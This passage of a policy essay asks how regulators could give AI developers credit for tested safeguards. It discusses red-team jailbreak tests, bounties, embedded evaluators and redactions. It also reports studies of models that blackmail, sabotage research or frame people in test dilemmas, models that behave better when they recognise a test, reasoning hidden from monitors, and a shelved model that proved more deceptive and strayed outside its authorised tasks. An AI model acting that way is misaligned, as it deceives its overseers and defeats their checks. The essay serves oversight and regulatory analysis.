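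Some changes should end the credit before then. If a developer retrains a model, gives it new tools or releases it to many more people, old tests may no longer reflect what the model can do. The developer might keep its credit for an unchanged filter after a quick retest, but it would have to show again that it had not missed a dangerous ability.

A developer can also lose credit after an incident. If criminals get past the filter more often than the developer predicted, the developer loses the 20 per cent it earned for that prediction, and the linear correction rises from 60 to 80. If investigators find that the model recognised tests and behaved better during them, most of the other evidence becomes doubtful and the correction should return to 100. To avoid what happened in Edinburgh, the rule should restore the correction automatically and make the developer earn the credit again.

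This gives developers a reason to hide incidents. The reporting deadlines in California and New York would help only if concealing an incident cost a developer more than losing the credit. In New York, fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. The act applies to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and a developer that size might lose far more than the fine if a higher correction delayed a major release.

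### Who could check the evidence?

Outside evaluators began working inside the two best-known American developers only in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

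The terms for embedded evaluators differ considerably. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Two of OpenAI's assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

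| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions and may decline to confirm what its employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

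Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

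A developer could still earn a reduction if its evaluator had only narrow access. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. That could support credit for finding problems in that run, but not for a filter on the finished product. The regulator would have to match each score to what the evaluator could examine.

OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A regulator could penalize such refusals by treating the evidence as the developer's own, which would keep the score at 0.25.

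Redactions matter more, because they can hide the reasons for a score. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence.

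Outsiders who read the redacted assessment have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the full version in confidence, much as Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Amodei's proposals also provide for sharing sensitive information with evaluators or regulators.

Access to private material can change the conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where it considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also thought it plausible that the models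 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The numerical disagreement was small, but a small difference can decide the outcome when a rule depends on a threshold.

It is also unsettled who should pay evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. Yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve participating staff.

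Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A regulator offering credit would have to write those standards first. It could also charge every developer a fee and choose the evaluators itself, which would deal with the conflict of interest that Flyvbjerg found among transport consultants.

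### Flat corrections, fixed requirements and liability

The simplest alternative is to apply the same correction to every developer. A flat uplift can discourage mitigation in construction, but a flat multiplier on AI risk does not. If a new filter lowers a developer's estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, multiplying both estimates by 100 still leaves a tenfold drop, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The Treasury's argument about incentives is therefore weaker for AI developers.

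A flat correction doesn't reward evidence. A developer that pays for thorough outside testing gets the same result as one that guesses, provided they submit the same estimate. This favours developers willing to guess low. But a flat correction requires no scoring, so a regulator with few expert staff might accept the unfairness.

Fixed safeguard requirements don't require anyone to estimate the probability of a disaster. The regulator might require a filter to stop 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in a standard test, much as the British authorities require a separate automatic shut-off at certain fuel depots. Inspectors can check whether a developer complies, and the developer cannot make up for a missing safeguard by claiming to be good at something else.

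However, a developer gains nothing from doing better than the requirement, and may train its model to pass the test. Cotra similarly notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game existing alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei's proposed power to block models is more flexible because it depends on whether the overall risk is unacceptable, but officials would need some way to estimate that risk, and the problem of the developer's optimism would return.

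Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, so the regulator does not need to correct an estimate in advance. This works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a developer worth £50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is £5 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for £20 million a year would therefore benefit society but leave the company's owners worse off.

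Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, and an insurer might charge developers with well-tested safeguards lower premiums. But that discount would also be an earned reduction, so the insurer would need the evidence about rare disasters that the regulator lacks.

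## Can AI safeguards be shown to work well enough to earn a reduction?

Developers can test whether their safeguards stop people from misusing a model, and outsiders can repeat the tests. That evidence could support some reduction in the regulator's correction. Evidence about how the model itself behaves is weaker, because training that improves its test results may not improve its behaviour elsewhere, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

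A developer can argue that misuse is unlikely either because the model lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards keep people from using it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats both as kinds of safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It is getting harder to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure. As models become too capable for the tests to measure, developers have to rely more on their safeguards.

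### From test results to a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn tests of its safeguards into a number. Half of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the method builds on the institute's principles for evaluating safeguards. Their imaginary developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report weaknesses. It then estimates the remaining risk in five steps:

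1. Experts write a set of dangerous requests that represents the help an attacker would need.
2. A red team, whose members are paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers. The developer records how long this takes and scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).
3. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate team measures, and draws a curve of requests answered against time spent.
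4. Experts estimate how many people a year would attempt the harm, how long they would persist, how much damage a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without AI and with an unprotected model.
5. The developer uses the curve from step 3 to work out how far the safeguards slow attackers down, and calculates the risk that remains.

The calculation in the last step is:

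expected damage a year = attempts a year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average accounts for how long different attackers persist. The developer does this calculation with its protected model and again without the model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. The calculation treats safeguards only as a delay. An attacker who takes *e* weeks to get past the safeguards and then does *w* weeks of useful work has the same chance of success as one who works for *w* weeks with an unprotected model.

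Suppose 20 people a year attempt a cyberattack that would cause £1 billion of damage. Fifteen give up after 10 weeks and five persist for 30. With an unprotected model, an attacker's chance of success is zero for the first five weeks and then rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. The red team finds that for each week of useful work, an attacker spends another week and a half getting past the safeguards. Those who give up after 10 weeks therefore get four weeks of useful work done, and those who persist for 30 get 12.

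| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 30 weeks | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 0.4% | £20m |
| Unprotected model | 1% | 5% | £400m |
| Protected model | 0% | 1.4% | £70m |

The safeguards reduce the model's added damage by 87 per cent, from £380 million a year to £50 million. But if real attackers got past them twice as fast as the red team did, the added damage would be about £123 million a year. Because the estimate's accuracy depends on the red team, Clymer and colleagues want its members to be more skilled than the attackers, to earn more when they succeed, and to own no shares in the developer.

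The developer's own estimate already includes the benefit of the safeguards, so any reduction in the correction depends on how far outsiders can confirm the figures. Outsiders can repeat the red team's work and compare times, but they cannot test how many people will attempt an attack or how long they will persist. Evidence about the filters should therefore not reduce the correction applied to those guesses.

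Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer could make each one cautious. One assumption is that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The calculation also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so the result would not justify credit for resisting a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

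### Bounties and their limits

Safeguards have often failed such tests. Clymer and colleagues cite 2024 joint tests by the British and American government institutes indicating that existing models were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). Developers now look for jailbreaks themselves, publish some results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and pay outsiders who find more.

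According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme. In October it said it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The comparison is useful because the bounty hunters provide a standard that the company did not set. But Anthropic judged the result itself, so the result would score 0.25 on the scale imagined for the AI regulator until an outsider repeated the comparison.

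A bounty that nobody wins is also weaker evidence than it might seem. If 300 independent attacks all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attacks to fail. Real attacks are also not independent. Once someone finds a jailbreak that works on almost any request, others can copy it, and a success rate near zero can quickly approach 100 per cent.

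The tested safeguard also has to be the one in use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest assessment, describes how Anthropic lowered an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in a filter. A regulator would therefore need evidence that a safeguard worked in tests and that it operated throughout the period for which the developer claimed credit.

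### Numerical credit from expert judgement

A regulator could ask experts for the figures that tests cannot supply. In 2025, for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. A memo from the institute summarises their forecasts for 2028 under different assumptions about AI and protective measures.

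| Assumption | Median expert's forecast of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI models gain certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same abilities, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The protective measures remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds. In the regulator's terms, that is a credit of about 92 per cent, based entirely on judgement.

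An AI developer could not claim all of it. DNA suppliers would carry out the screening, and the forecast covers both measures together, so it does not show how much the models' safeguards contribute. The experts also judged a scenario with safeguards across the industry, not one company's filter. The survey is more useful for deciding which safeguards matter than how well one developer's version works.

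### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Filters help little if the model itself causes the harm, for example by sabotaging research it was asked to do. Developers try to prevent this through alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as they intend. They can train on only a tiny fraction of the situations the model will meet, so the training's value depends on how well it carries over to the rest.

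Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly with two older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text. However, training on dilemmas that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The researchers considered such training risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

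The results carried over better when the researchers instead trained the model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas, so the AI never had to choose whether to misbehave. This matched the best results on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

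Two models could therefore have almost the same score on a test and deserve different amounts of credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail. Yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A regulator that saw only the blackmail rate would have given Sonnet too much credit. Regulators could avoid this by keeping some tests secret and asking developers to disclose whether they had trained on anything similar.

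*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging about alignment training in general. Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote in December that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that carried over in their experiments, because Lindsey is describing how often training fails to do so. A developer should therefore earn credit only if it shows that a method worked on the model it wants to release, not simply for using a promising one.

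### Models that recognise a test

Even secret tests can mislead if the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than the company believes.

The effect on credit can be large. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves normally in the rest. Its rate of misbehaviour in real use will be ten times the rate in testing. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, the real rate will be 100 times higher, and a correction of 100 would leave no margin for any other error. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. Three thousand tests without misbehaviour would normally suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000, but if the model recognised 90 per cent of them, only 300 were informative, which suggests a rate below 1 in 100.

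Anthropic argues that this awareness only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this and thinks the problem would be worse in a dangerously misaligned model. A model trying to avoid correction has a reason to behave well when it suspects a test, which a merely careless model lacks, so tests may be least reliable for the most dangerous models.

Developers can look for signs of awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this check is becoming less useful. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.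 Until outsiders can confirm that these methods detect awareness reliably, a regulator would have good reason to limit the credit it gives for good behaviour in tests.

### How accurate have developers' reports been?

A developer whose past assessments were accurate would have a better claim to a smaller correction, just as Flyvbjerg would accept a lower uplift from a team that had repeatedly beaten the average. Anthropic's record is the most useful because METR has reviewed several of its reports.

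METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, although some of the analysis needed more work. However, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion.

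Anthropic's report of August 2026 covered this risk again, and METR questioned the company's public claim that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR's own estimate for October was about two, but Brinsa notes that the evaluators would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Given that range, Anthropic's estimate was reasonable, but the company stated it too firmly.

It also went out of date quickly. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate because of AI. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, less than three months after publishing the report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected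 from future models.

These reviews test Anthropic's reasoning more than its accuracy, because when METR agrees that a risk was low, it is giving a second opinion, not reporting an outturn. The terms of the reviews have also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

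The August report also contains something like an optimism-bias uplift. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument implied that the risk from misaligned models was very low, but the company rated it "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz accepts that rating but is not satisfied by the reasoning. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or escaping the company's control, and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that defences built for these eight threats are weak evidence of protection against one that isn't on the list. His objection is another reason to set a floor on the correction.

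In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A company has little reason to invent a result that delays its own product, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect some problems and that its managers sometimes act on them.

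Passing a test is stronger evidence when some models fail it. Suppose one in five new models has a serious flaw, and a test rejects 80 per cent of the flawed models and 5 per cent of the sound ones. A model that passes has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, compared with 20 per cent if the test never rejected anything. One shelved model is not enough to estimate what proportion of flawed models OpenAI's tests reject, but a regulator could ask developers to report all their failed tests and what they did next. The regulator would also need to know whether a later version passed because the developer had fixed the fault or because it had trained the model on the test.

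### Checking forecasts without a catastrophe

For the most serious harms, nobody can compare estimates with outcomes soon enough to be useful. The median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5 per cent without protective measures and 0.4 per cent with them. Suppose a regulator wants to know which of these is the actual risk. Ten years without an epidemic would have an 86 per cent chance at the higher risk and a 96 per cent chance at the lower. If the regulator began by thinking the two figures equally likely, it would end the decade only 53 per cent confident in the lower one.

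One reply is to check forecasts of intermediate events, which researchers can measure sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes such a check. Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to AI models helped novices with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that access made no significant difference to whether the 153 participants completed a core set of tasks.

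Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason to be cautious about the expert figures in the 2025 survey, though misjudging a laboratory trial does not prove that the experts misjudged the risk of epidemics. After participants saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the epidemic risk moved closer together and, in most cases, fell slightly. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would double.

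A regulator could use forecasts like these to agree in advance how much a trial result would change a developer's correction, so that the developer could not explain away a bad result. Estimating the effect on real-world risk would still require judgement, since no trial can show whether a fivefold benefit in the laboratory doubles the risk of an epidemic.

Near misses can supply more data and show whether safeguards fail together. Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a separate monitor is supposed to miss 1 in 10 of those. If the failures are independent, 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests gets past both. To check, testers send dangerous requests until 200 have passed the filter. The monitor should catch about 180 of these. If it catches only 120, it misses 40 per cent of the requests that get past the filter, and the combined failure rate is 1 in 250. Testers have to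 send the requests themselves, because in ordinary use nobody would know about the ones both safeguards missed.

This test is harder to run on safeguards against a misaligned model. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, which would let them act against the company's intentions without revealing it in their reasoning. If three safeguards each fail one time in 10, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has an ability that defeats all three, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 48, not the 1 in 1,000 found by multiplying the three rates. Planted tests would miss the problem if the model hid the ability during testing. A developer might therefore earn credit for showing that each safeguard works on its own, but not for a combined failure rate that assumes they fail independently.

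Incident reports add evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that its models took during evaluations and internal work. The number of incidents is hard to interpret by itself, because a developer that looks harder will find more. Monitoring can also miss incidents. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed some only when it reviewed its records much later.

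It would be fairer to judge developers by how closely the incidents match their predictions. A developer that forecast 20 incidents and found 22 deserves more credit than one that forecast none and found three, if both searched equally hard. Rewarding accurate predictions also gives developers less reason to hide incidents than rewarding low totals would. They could still make high forecasts to be safe, so the regulator would have to use the same forecasts to calculate the risk.

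### Adaptive attackers and changing models

A ground survey stays mostly valid until construction starts, but a test of an AI filter can go out of date quickly because attackers adapt to the filter. They can share methods, buy them from one another and use newer AI models to find more. A result from June may therefore be a poor guide to the same filter in September, even if the developer has changed nothing.

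Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team keep working after release, with access to any jailbreaks that appear online or on black markets. If the results suggest that risk will exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a jailbreak suddenly appearing that defeated every safeguard. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack. The plan would fail for harms that take only days, and they don't solve that problem.

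The simulation suggests basing an expiry date on how long risk would take to pass the limit after a safeguard failed, rather than picking a round number. If that would take three months, six months of credit would be too long unless someone kept testing the safeguard in the meantime. For harms that take days, a developer could hardly earn any credit from periodic tests, and would need safeguards that still worked when the main filter failed.

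Models also change. Letting credit expire quickly limits the damage from relying on old evidence, but outsiders then have to repeat their work every few months. This is practical for a filter, because they can rerun a fixed set of attacks and add new ones. It is much less practical for claims about a model's character, which may take months to investigate, and by then the developer may already have replaced the model.
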